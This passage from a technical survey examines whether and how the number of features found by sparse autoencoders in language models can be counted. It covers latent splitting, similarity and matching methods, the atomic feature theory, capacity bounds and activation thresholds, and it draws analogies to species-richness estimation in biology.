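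where *h<sub>j</sub>* and *h<sub>k</sub>* are the activations of the two latents and *E* is the average over tokens. It is 1 when the activations are always proportional and 0 when the latents never fire together. For causal similarity, a researcher removes each latent's contribution in turn, records how the model's output changes, and compares the changes across inputs.

Direction similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. If all activations lie along one direction and differ only in strength, one latent could fire when the strength is 2 or less, and another when it is more than 2. Their directions are identical, but they never fire together, so direction similarity is 1 and activation similarity is 0. If activations instead always contain two perpendicular directions in equal amounts, an SAE could use one latent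 for each direction. The two latents would always fire together at the same strength, so direction similarity would be 0 and activation similarity would be 1.

Causal similarity doesn't settle such disagreements, because it also depends on the latents firing together. If the output responds linearly to changes in the activation, causal similarity equals activation similarity multiplied by the cosine similarity between the two directions' effects on the output. So two latents that never fire together have a causal similarity of 0, even if they change the output in the same way when they fire. Latents with nearly identical directions can also have opposite effects, if the output depends only on the small part in which the directions differ.

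These differences matter for splitting. In the simplest kind of split, the new latents have the same direction and divide the old latent's tokens among themselves:

| Basis of comparison | Do the new latents match one another? |
|---|---|
| Direction | Yes, completely |
| Activation pattern | No, because they never fire together |
| Effect on output | No, for the same reason |
| Explanation | Depends on how detailed the explanations are |

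An explainer model could describe both the digit latent and the letter latent as "base64 strings", in which case they would count as one feature. If its instructions asked for more detail, it could describe the same latents differently, and they would count as two.

Some researchers instead look for a broad latent that fires whenever a narrower one does. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that this overlap test can pair unrelated latents. In one SAE, a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", also fired weakly on political words such as "Republican", so the test classed a latent for political words as a special case of the time latent. Another latent fired on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, but it passed the test as the broader version of many others. Cao and colleagues also require both latents' directions to align with a probe for the narrower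 concept, which rules out the pairing of the political and time latents.

Even with a good similarity measure, a cutoff doesn't fully determine the groups. Suppose latent B's direction is 30 degrees from those of latents A and C, which are 60 degrees apart. The cosine similarity is 0.87 between B and each of the others, and 0.50 between A and C. With a cutoff of 0.80, B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other. A rule that joins any chain of matches gives one group, while a rule that requires every pair to match gives two. The choice of rule could change the count a lot when many latents tile a feature manifold.

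### Matching one latent to several

Pairing each latent with its closest counterpart works poorly when one dictionary has a single latent for something that another splits among several. Suvorikova and colleagues address this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible. They weight each latent by its share of the dictionary's total energy, where a latent's energy is its average squared activation. A transport plan then assigns the weight of every latent in the first dictionary to latents in the second. It can divide a latent's weight among several counterparts, but each counterpart must receive exactly its own weight in total.

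If *P<sub>jk</sub>* is the weight that latent *j* assigns to latent *k*, the plan's cost is

$$\sum_{j,k}P_{jk}\,c_{jk}, \qquad c_{jk}=2(1-\rho_{jk})$$

The cost ranges from 0, when all the weight goes to pairs of latents with the same activation pattern, to 2, when it all goes to pairs that never fire together. The method chooses the plan that minimizes this cost plus a smoothing term, which makes the solution unique and spreads a little weight over less similar pairs.

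Suppose a latent with energy *m* splits into latents with the same direction and energies *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Wherever new latent *i* fires, its activation equals the old latent's, so the average product of the two is *m<sub>i</sub>*. Their activation similarity is therefore

$$\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}}=\sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

If three new latents have 50%, 30% and 20% of the energy, their similarities to the old latent are 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. A rule requiring a similarity of 0.80 would match none of them. The transport plan describes the split correctly by assigning 50%, 30% and 20% of the old latent's weight to the three new latents. It can also represent absorption. In the artificial data with four features, if the smoothing were negligible, the plan would assign 80% of the common feature's weight to the latent that still represents it alone and 20% to the combined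 latent.

The result for splits is limited because it considers only the old latent and its replacements. All the weight must move between them, so every possible plan gives the same answer. In a full dictionary, some of the weight could go to unrelated latents. The total transport cost also makes a fine split look like a large difference. If a latent splits evenly into 100, each new latent has a similarity of 0.1 to the old one, and the cost is 1.8 out of a possible 2. With direction similarity, the cost would be 0, since all the directions are the same. Optimal transport allows one latent to match several, but the researcher still has to choose how to measure similarity.

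The main experiments compare SAEs of equal size trained from different random starts, so they don't test how the method handles splits between dictionaries of different sizes. In TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories, the average cost between five SAEs of 64 latents was 1.03 on stories about animals and 1.05 on stories about families. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.023 to 0.030. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, each with ten SAEs of 3,072 latents, the interval for the same comparison included zero. Part of each cost comes from smoothing, which makes the cost positive even when an SAE is compared with itself.

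One pair of latents in TinyStories-1M shows why a yes-or-no match can mislead. Both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight, so nearly half of the second latent corresponds to other latents.

Weakly active latents also matched less well. In the three larger models, the most energetic latents had half of the energy and accounted for 16–29% of the total cost. The least energetic had a tenth of the energy but accounted for 28–40% of the cost. Raw feature counts weight every latent equally, so these poorly matched latents affect them more than they affect an energy-weighted comparison.

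### How biologists choose a DNA threshold

Biologists face a similar choice when they identify species from DNA in water or soil. They group similar sequences into clusters and often count each cluster as a species. By convention, sequences that differ by more than 3% usually go into separate clusters.

Brown, Chain and colleagues (2015), in *Divergence thresholds and divergent biodiversity estimates*, tested this rule on small aquatic animals whose species they already knew. They sequenced part of one gene from mixed samples and clustered the results, with and without sequences that appeared only once:

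| Sample | Species successfully sequenced | Clusters at 3%, without singletons | Clusters at 3%, with singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One animal per species | 49 | 57 | 82 |
| Up to 23 animals per species | 13 | 23 | 38 |

The count was too high in every case, by a factor of nearly three in the worst case. Lowering the threshold to 1% or 2% produced many more clusters but almost no additional species.

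Raising the threshold wouldn't solve the problem either. In separate tests on groups of animals from one species, some groups formed a single cluster at a threshold of 1%, while others still formed several at 10%. The reference sequences of two brine shrimp species differed by only 0.25%, so any threshold high enough to keep the more variable species together would merge these two. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend different thresholds for different groups of animals.

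How difference was measured also mattered. One kind of shrimp needed a threshold of 10% because its DNA sequences differed by a single 36-letter gap, which the program counted as 36 differences. Likewise, two latents can look similar or different depending on whether a researcher compares their directions or their activations.

Similarity cutoffs for latents probably have the same weakness, because some features may split into latents with very similar directions and others into latents with less similar ones. Brown and colleagues could check their clusters against a list of known species, but no such list exists for most of what a language model represents.

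### An accurate estimate of a split feature

Better estimates of unseen latents don't correct for splitting. Suppose a latent in a small dictionary fires on 400 tokens per million, and a larger dictionary replaces it with 100 latents that each fire on 4 tokens per million. No two of them fire on the same token. A researcher runs both dictionaries on 100,000 independently chosen tokens.

Each narrow latent fires 0.4 times on average, so its chance of firing at least once is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 33%. It has about a 26.8% chance of firing exactly once and about a 5.4% chance of firing exactly twice.

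| | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents for this property | 1 | 100 |
| Expected firings in total | 40 | 40 |
| Latents seen | 1 | 33 |
| Seen exactly once | 0 | 27 |
| Seen exactly twice | 0 | 5 |
| Chao estimate | 1 | 100 |

With tokens as the sampling units, the Chao2 formula gives 33 + 26.8²/(2 × 5.36), or about 100, using the expected counts before rounding. This estimate of the number of latents is exactly right because all 100 are equally common. But together they cover what a single latent covers in the smaller dictionary. If the two dictionaries came from different models, the model with the larger dictionary would appear to have 99 more features, even though both models might represent the same property equally well.

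Changing the amount of text doesn't help. With a million tokens, the researcher would see about 98 of the 100 latents. With 10,000 tokens, they would see about four, which is closer to one only because the sample contains so few firings. To count the property once, the researcher has to group the latents before applying the estimator, or use a diversity measure that gives less weight to similar latents.

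### Training SAEs that split less

Several recent training methods try to prevent the problem instead of correcting for it afterwards. C2R, by Jin and colleagues, adds a penalty for pairs of latents with similar directions. For each latent in a pair, the penalty includes the square root of the sum of its squared activations across a batch of tokens. If a feature has strength 1 on 100 tokens, a single latent for it adds √100, or 10. Two latents that each cover half of those tokens add √50 + √50, or about 14.1, so training favours a single latent. The penalty increases with the similarity of the directions and is zero for latents at right angles.

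Jin and colleagues compared C2R with BatchTopK, with Matryoshka SAEs, and with OrtSAE, which penalizes similar directions without considering how strongly the latents fire. They trained each design five times on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents:

| Method | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 1.10 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 1.06 | 0.930 |
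| C2R | 6.6% | 1.04 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 1.07 | 0.931 |

The reduction in absorption is large. Matryoshka reduces it most, but reconstructs the model's behaviour slightly less well than the others. The evidence on splitting is much weaker. Even BatchTopK used only about 28 or 29 latents for the 26 letters, compared with 27 for C2R, and that difference is within the reported uncertainty. Interpretability scores were nearly the same for all four methods, so a test based on them would not have revealed the differences in absorption.

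Less splitting doesn't necessarily lower the count either. C2R keeps more than 99% of its latents in use, so any latents it frees by avoiding splits must be used for something else. They may represent new features, but a test on first letters can't show this. Jin and colleagues also warn that the penalty may suppress real distinctions between features whose directions are moderately similar.

Tree SAE, the design by Cao and colleagues, keeps both broad and narrow latents. It assigns narrower latents to a broader one and lets them fire only when the broader one does. On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, both Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had less splitting and absorption than TopK SAEs. A researcher could use such a tree to count base64 once at the broad level or several times at the narrow level, and compare two models at the same level. However, some pairs in the tree still fail the test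 of whether their directions are related. Tree SAEs also have many more dead latents than other designs, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure.

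## Does a model have a fixed number of features?

Some work on SAEs treats features the way an ecologist treats the beetle species in a wood, assuming that there is a definite number even if nobody will ever find them all. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), for example, supposes that each layer has an ideal number of concepts, and that an SAE with more latents than this has too many. If no such number exists, we can't find it by improving the estimator or the rule for matching latents.

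### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Complete means that nothing is missing, and atomic means that no feature divides into smaller ones. They argue that the sets of features SAEs find are neither complete nor atomic.

Leask and colleagues test completeness with SAE stitching, which copies a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one for the same layer and measures the change in error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, which the stitched SAE now adds twice, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

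Testing every combination of latents would take too much computing, so they sort latents by direction instead. A latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below a cutoff. They chose 0.7 for GPT-2 small, because latents below that value tended to reduce the error, and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. A latent whose closest match has a similarity of 0.5 would count as novel in GPT-2 small but not in Gemma 2 2B.

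In a comparison of SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 small, 657 of the larger SAE's latents (43%) were novel and 879 (57%) were reconstruction latents. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. One novel latent, which fired on the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fired than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. Between SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a match, so the novel latents came mainly from the increase in size.

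Novel latents show that the smaller dictionary is incomplete, but they are consistent with a fixed list of features. If the larger SAE had kept all 768 features of the smaller one and found 768 more from the same list, half of its latents would have been novel, close to the 43% observed. The reconstruction latents are harder to reconcile with a fixed list. There are 879 of them and only 768 latents in the smaller SAE for them to match, so some must share a counterpart, as happens when a feature splits. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, which suggests that they combine features.

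Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a blue square activates two. A larger SAE could use nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Training for sparsity favours the second arrangement, so the count rises from six to nine although the model represents nothing new.

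### Decomposing the latents themselves

If larger SAEs learn combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents instead of a model's activations. They trained a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents" on 49,152 latents for GPT-2 small, with about four meta-latents active for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

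To check whether these decompositions were meaningful, they gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own explanation from five options. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, whereas guessing would be right 20% of the time. The meta-latents also pointed in similar directions to the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

This is good evidence that latents in a large dictionary share parts, but weaker evidence that they consist entirely of those parts, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The other 45% might include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

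Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of features, and they advise researchers to pick the size that suits the task. When they used single latents to predict known properties of text, the best size varied across eight datasets. But they tested only two fairly small models, and they are unsure whether canonical features exist. A model could have a fixed list of features that these SAEs failed to find.

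### Are features the basic parts of meaning?

A fixed list of features would be easy to understand if features were the basic parts from which a model builds meanings, as "royal", "male" and "leader" might together make up "king". This seems to fit how SAEs rebuild each activation, by adding latents together, but Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that parts can be combined this way without being parts of meaning. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many columns would be identical. The same column could then help rebuild many different words, but it would reveal nothing about what those words mean.

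Many latents also look too specific to be basic parts. Grindrod's random sample of 25 from Gemma 2 2B included latents for roofing materials, air conditioning and video compression standards. A dictionary with tens of millions of latents has far more entries than the model's vocabulary has tokens, so the SAE doesn't have to find a small set of basic meanings.

Grindrod instead places features alongside words in a network, where each item's meaning depends on how similar it is to the others. Philosophers call this kind of view holism. No level of the network is more basic than the rest, so there is no obvious level of detail at which to stop counting features.

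A network does need separate items, however, and features are directions in a continuous space. There is a third direction between any two, so if every direction were a feature, the number of features would be infinite. Grindrod answers that most of the directions in between mean nothing. We wouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, for example. This answer relies on intuition, and it works less well for feature manifolds such as colours, where a direction between those for red and orange may represent a real shade. The number of features then depends on how finely someone divides the range. Grindrod's argument leaves open whether there is a definite number of clearly separate features, because a network can have a definite number of items even if none of them is basic.

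### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the case for a fixed list. They start from a postulate, a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis. For every text *x*, the model's activation vector *f*(*x*) is exactly

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

where **a***<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i* and *z<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is its strength, which is never negative. There are *M* features in total, and at most *K* of them are present in any one text.

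The postulate also requires that the features can be recovered from the activation. If **A** is the matrix of all the directions, there must be some γ above zero such that

$$\|\mathbf{A}\mathbf{v}\|\ge\gamma\|\mathbf{v}\|$$

for every vector **v** with at most 2*K* non-zero entries. The number 2*K* comes from comparing two descriptions of the same text. If each uses at most *K* features, their difference has at most 2*K* non-zero entries. If both gave the same activation, **A** would turn that difference into zero, which the condition allows only when the descriptions are identical.

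Peng and colleagues then prove that the list is unique if the inputs are varied enough. Every set of *K* features must occur together in some inputs, and their strengths must vary so much that no finite collection of lower-dimensional spaces, such as lines or planes, contains all the combinations. They call this condition *K*-richness, though it refers to the variety of the inputs, not the number of features.

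Under these conditions, any other dictionary with *M* directions and at most *K* active at once must have the same directions in a different order. A dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly and meets the same recovery condition needs at least *K* active features on some text, and at least 2*K* if it has fewer than *M* directions. With a million features and *K* = 100, leaving out a single direction would raise the number needed for some text from 100 to at least 200.

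The example of colours and shapes shows why the strengths have to vary. The nine-latent dictionary works perfectly if "blue" and "square" always occur at equal strength, because one latent can then represent both, but it fails if their strengths vary independently, because a single direction can't produce every mixture of the two.

*K*-richness is very demanding. A million features taken 100 at a time give more than 10<sup>440</sup> sets, and each would have to occur. The condition also fails if one feature appears only alongside another. Strictly speaking, no model with a limit on the length of its input can meet it, because a finite number of texts gives a finite number of combinations, which always fit on a finite number of lines. The theorem therefore describes an idealized model. It also doesn't prove that atomic features exist, and Peng and colleagues accept that a reader might doubt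 the postulate because the conclusion is so strong.

### What smaller dictionaries should find

An SAE will usually have far fewer latents than the model has atomic features, so Peng and colleagues also work out what an undersized dictionary should learn. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the share of texts that contain feature *i*, with the features ordered from most to least common. For a dictionary of *m* latents, the tail is the total for all the features after the first *m*:

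$$T(m)=\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

Their recovery principle guarantees that the SAE recovers every feature for which *p<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*), where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. The guarantee requires that the SAE allow *K* active latents and that its error be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also requires that no feature occur only when another does, although a second theorem covers families made up of a general feature and two more specific ones. The theorems have computer-checked proofs.

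A larger dictionary has a smaller tail, so the guarantee extends further down the list. Suppose *p<sub>i</sub>* falls in proportion to *i*<sup>−*a*</sup>, with *a* above 1. The tail is then roughly proportional to *m*<sup>1−*a*</sup>. Setting *i*<sup>−*a*</sup> equal to this and ignoring constants puts the last guaranteed feature at *i* = *m*<sup>1−1/*a*</sup>. If *a* is 2, the theorem guarantees only ten times as many features for a dictionary 100 times larger. In the paper's simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of features than the theorem guarantees.

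If the principle holds in real models, many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that occur often in both texts. Large dictionaries should also contain both general features and their more specific versions, even if the general ones disappeared at medium sizes.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The researchers trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on 90 million texts. The number of latents active for each text rose from 32 in the smallest SAE to 128 in the largest. They paired latents one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

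In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of Gemini's latents and 69% of Nemotron's had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. Matching latents by activation pattern instead of direction gave 60% and 66%. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. Similar texts might produce some overlap with any method, so the researchers repeated the comparison with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. It gave an overlap of at most 15%, and usually about 1%.

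For the third prediction they used places, species and the first letters of words. On average, recovery was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents for every level of detail. The clearest example of a feature that disappears and returns is "starts with *a*" in the Gemini SAEs. The table gives the share of words on which the general latent fired:

| Words starting with | 512 latents | 2,048 latents | 131,072 latents |
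|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 96% | 24% | 95% |
| ah | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those words. Each one's direction mixed the general feature with its specific one, as in feature absorption. The largest dictionary again had the general latent, and it also had a purer latent for each pair of letters.

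The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too low an L0, which could reconcile their results with those of Leask and colleagues. Leask and colleagues studied GPT-2 SAEs with an L0 between 35 and 44 at every size, from 768 to 98,304 latents. If the atomic theory is right, combined latents such as the one for Einstein should separate into their parts in large dictionaries with a higher L0. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment on such dictionaries would test this.

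### Does the list end?

The tests don't show how many atomic features there are, or even that the number is finite. Peng and colleagues describe *M* as unknown and probably very large. An endless list of features could also include common ones that persist across dictionaries. The results are also consistent with common features forming a stable list while rarer latents depend on the dictionary. About 30% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary, and the largest dictionary can't be tested this way because there is no larger one.

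The criterion for a match is also fairly loose, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows two directions to be about 46 degrees apart. Unrelated directions in a 3,072-dimensional space almost never come that close by chance, so the matches are real, but two matched latents may still represent somewhat different things.

The results also don't establish that language models that generate text have atomic features. Peng and colleagues suggest the activations inside such models as a natural next test. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does study generative models, including Gemma 2, Qwen3.5 and two image generators, but it uses its own definition of an atom. That definition requires the overlap between any two directions to be below 1/(2*K* − 1), where *K* is the maximum number of directions active at once. When *K* is 50, the limit is about 0.01. The paper's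 preferred SAE design scored above 98 out of 100 for "stability" in every setting.

That score measures whether the directions in one dictionary are distinct, not whether they would reappear in another, so two SAEs of different sizes could both score 100 and contain different features. Hu and colleagues also compared their atoms with a database that breaks word meanings into basic units, and most units corresponded to several atoms from different layers. Even an accurate count of atoms would therefore not be a count of human concepts.

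### How many features would fit?

Richness could also mean capacity, the number of features a layer has room for. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) derive bounds on this number in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose at most *k* features are active at once, each with a strength of at most 1, and any two directions overlap by at most ε/*k*. Measuring along one feature's direction then picks up at most *k* × ε/*k* = ε of interference from the others. The number of directions with so little overlap grows exponentially with the dimension, so about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough for *m* features. They also prove that a layer needs nearly that many dimensions if each feature is to be read by a weighted sum.

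The guaranteed number of features, *m*, depends heavily on *k*, the number active together. Doubling *k* quadruples the number of dimensions required for the same *m*. If the number of dimensions is fixed, doubling *k* divides the logarithm of *m* by four, so a guarantee of 10<sup>24</sup> features would shrink to 10<sup>6</sup>.

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimates the capacity of particular models. The method first measures how much overlap a model tolerates between the vectors that represent tokens at its input. Guha sets this tolerance, ε, at the mean cosine similarity between those vectors plus two standard deviations. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, ε is 0.0645. A standard formula, fitted to random directions, would leave room for only 277 of them, although the model has 32,000 tokens. Guha therefore had a computer arrange up to 32,000 vectors to overlap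 as little as possible, and fitted a new formula to the results:

$$\text{capacity}=d\,e^{\,d\varepsilon^2/C},\qquad C\approx 1.293$$

Here *d* is the dimension. A version with four fitted constants gives a capacity of about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B, the figure Guha reports. The simpler formula gives about 2.2 billion. Both fit the vectors Guha arranged almost perfectly, but even 40 million is more than a thousand times the number arranged, and the two formulas diverge when extrapolated that far.

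The estimated capacity is also sensitive to small changes in ε. In a model with 8,192 dimensions, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 increases it from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha considers the absolute values unreliable for this reason and recommends using the estimates only to compare models. That comparison still assumes that features tolerate the same overlap as token vectors, which nobody has shown.

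Capacity also differs from the number of features a model uses. An untrained model with 4,096 dimensions has learned nothing, but its random token vectors would give an ε of about 0.031, and Guha's four-constant formula would then give it a capacity of about 86,000 directions. In a trained model, the number of features in use also depends on what the training text contained and on how much the model's other parts can compute.

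### What would a count estimate?

If a model has no fixed list of features, a count describes how an SAE divides up a representation at one dictionary size and one L0. There would be no total for the count to approach, but two models could still be compared at the same level of detail, much as two languages can be compared by how many basic colour words they have.

Under the atomic theory, a model has a fixed total number of features, and the number of atomic features an SAE recovers is a lower bound on that total. The dictionaries of 4,096 latents contained about 2,970 persistent latents for Gemini and 2,840 for Nemotron. That difference is almost no evidence of which model has more features, because the dictionary size capped both counts at 4,096. To compare the totals, researchers would need dictionaries so large that enlarging them further revealed no new features.

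The theory also suggests comparing which features two models have instead of how many. Peng and colleagues raise the possibility that different models draw on the same atomic features. In the largest dictionaries for Gemini and Nemotron, about 11,000 latents (8% of each dictionary) had matching activation patterns at a correlation cutoff of 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) did at 0.5, so the number of matches depends heavily on the cutoff.

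Researchers calculate a layer's capacity from its dimension and the overlap allowed between feature directions, without training an SAE. A count of latents doesn't estimate this capacity. Capacity could at most set an upper limit on the count, and a limit somewhere between 40 million and 2.2 billion would rarely rule out a count.

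## How do activation thresholds and interpretability tests change the count?

To count interpretable latents, researchers decide how strongly a latent must respond to be "on", how often it must be on to count, and how well an explanation must predict its activity. Stricter choices lower the count without changing the SAE, so two researchers with identical SAEs can report very different numbers.

### When is a latent on?

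SAE designs differ in which encoder outputs they keep. ReLU, used in the earliest SAEs, keeps every positive output. TopK keeps only the *k* largest, and JumpReLU keeps only those above each latent's own threshold. BatchTopK selects outputs across a whole training batch, so it needs another rule for single tokens. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) uses one fixed threshold for all latents, set so that *k* of them are active on average.

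The rules can disagree about the same encoder output:

| Latent | Encoder output | ReLU | TopK, *k* = 2 | JumpReLU (threshold) | Fixed threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | on | on | on (1.0) | on |
| B | 1.2 | on | on | off (1.5) | on |
| C | 0.4 | on | off | on (0.2) | on |
| D | 0.1 | on | off | off (0.3) | off |
| E | −0.6 | off | off | off (0.2) | off |

The table shows why "on" has no common meaning across the designs, although real SAEs learn different encoder weights under each rule and so would not differ in exactly this way. Under TopK, the threshold also changes from token to token. Latent C is off here because A and B are stronger, but it would be on, at the same strength, wherever A and B were inactive. If only five latents respond strongly to a token, TopK with *k* = 32 still keeps up to 27 weaker ones, and some latents may count as live only because they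 were kept in this way.

Some researchers set a higher threshold afterwards. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structures. Their SAE has 2,048 latents and keeps 256 of them for each amino acid in a protein, so the average latent is active on up to 12.5% of amino acids. They count a latent as firing only when its activation reaches 60% of its maximum. A larger sample tends to contain a higher maximum, which raises the threshold.

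An absolute threshold avoids that problem but affects layers unequally. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows example latents for Pythia-6.9B. The strongest activation is about 4.4 for one at layer 0 and 21.4 for one at layer 8. A threshold of 5 would remove all of the first latent's activations but keep the second's strongest ones.

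Weak activations are harder to interpret than strong ones, but they aren't just noise. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this with an intruder task. A judge sees five passages, four of which activate a latent at a similar strength, and has to find the one that doesn't, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 latents from a small language model, people were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time when the activations were among the strongest. Accuracy for the weakest tenth of activations was up to 20 percentage points lower than for the strongest tenth, but still well above chance.

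A high threshold removes some real responses along with the doubtful ones, and it can change what a latent appears to represent. Seven of the latents that Jedryszek and Crook examined responded strongly to one amino acid in some contexts and weakly to many of its other occurrences. Such a latent looks like a detector for a particular context when the threshold is high, but like a detector for the amino acid itself when it is low.

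### How often must a latent fire?

Researchers also exclude latents that fire too rarely, and their cut-offs vary. Korznikov and colleagues class a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one token in a million, while Templeton and colleagues did so only if it never fired in ten million tokens.

The effect of a cut-off depends on how firing rates are spread. For their artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues drew the frequencies log-uniformly between 10<sup>−5.5</sup> and 10<sup>−1.2</sup>, to imitate the long tail of rare latents in real SAEs. "Log-uniformly" means that every tenfold range, such as 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup>, contains the same number. If a dictionary's latents follow this pattern, a minimum firing rate *r* within the range keeps a share of

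$$\frac{-1.2-\log_{10} r}{-1.2-(-5.5)}=\frac{-1.2-\log_{10} r}{4.3}$$

For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, this gives:

| Minimum firing rate | Latents kept | Share of latents | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 14,479 | 88% | 99.99% |
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10,669 | 65% | 99.8% |
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 6,858 | 42% | 98.4% |

Each tenfold increase in the cut-off removes another 23% of the original dictionary. L0 would barely change, because the 58% of latents that fail the strictest cut-off account for less than 2% of the activations.

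Changing the cut-off can also change which SAE has the higher count. Suppose a second SAE has 12,000 latents with rates spread log-uniformly between 10<sup>−4.2</sup> and 10<sup>−1.2</sup>. Both SAEs have an L0 of a little over 100. The first has more latents above a cut-off of 10<sup>−5</sup>, 14,479 against 12,000, but the second has more above 10<sup>−4</sup>, 11,200 against 10,669. Reporting the count at several cut-offs would show such a reversal.

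Latents with firing rates near the cut-off can wrongly pass or fail by chance. In a sample of one million tokens, a minimum rate of 10<sup>−5</sup> requires at least ten firings. If firings are independent, a latent that fires seven times per million tokens on average has a 17% chance of passing, and one that averages 15 has a 7% chance of failing. These errors are more common when firings cluster within documents.

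Some researchers also exclude the most active latents. Jedryszek and Crook, for instance, screened out 9 of 150 sampled latents because they fired too often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that several studies have found latents that fire on more than 10% or 50% of tokens, and that it was unclear whether these were artefacts of training. The paper argues that they reflect real properties, such as a token's position in the text. An upper limit on how often a latent can fire could therefore remove some of the features that a model uses most.

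### False singletons

Rare species are similarly hard to count in microbiology because sequencing errors create false singletons, which are species that appear only once in the data. Software may classify a misread sequence as a new species, and the same error seldom occurs twice.

Chiu and Chao discard the observed number of singletons and estimate the true one from the species seen two, three and four times. The first step uses the same inequality as Chao1, moved up by one, so that doubletons and species seen three times set a lower bound on the number seen once:

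$$f_1 \ge \frac{2f_2^2}{3f_3}$$

They then use a version of the Good–Turing formula to estimate how far this bound falls short, and add the difference:

$$\hat f_1=\frac{2f_2^2}{3f_3}+2f_2\left(\frac{f_2}{3f_3}-\frac{f_3}{4f_4}\right)$$

One of their datasets contains 9,988 sequences of virus DNA from pig faeces. Of the 8,833 apparent species, 8,025 appeared only once (singletons), 605 twice, 129 three times and 41 four times. The lower bound is about 1,892 singletons, and the correction adds 940, for a total of about 2,831. Using this total instead of 8,025 lowers the Chao1 estimate from 62,057 species to 10,261.

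The correction can also change which sample appears richer. In a second sample, from reclaimed water, it lowers the Chao1 estimate from 70,299 to 7,134. The water had a higher estimate than the pig faeces before the correction and a lower one afterwards. Neither pair of estimates can properly rank the samples, but the reversal shows how much the false singletons affected the result.

The method works only if the counts for two, three and four sightings are reliable and large enough. Kortmann, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, applied it to DNA from 1,259 samples of trapped insects. They had to adapt it because sparse data could give a negative estimate of the number of singletons. For example, ten species seen twice, ten seen three times and two seen four times would give about −12. The formula also doesn't identify which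 singletons are false, so they removed the surplus at random. They repeated this five times, and their later results varied little.

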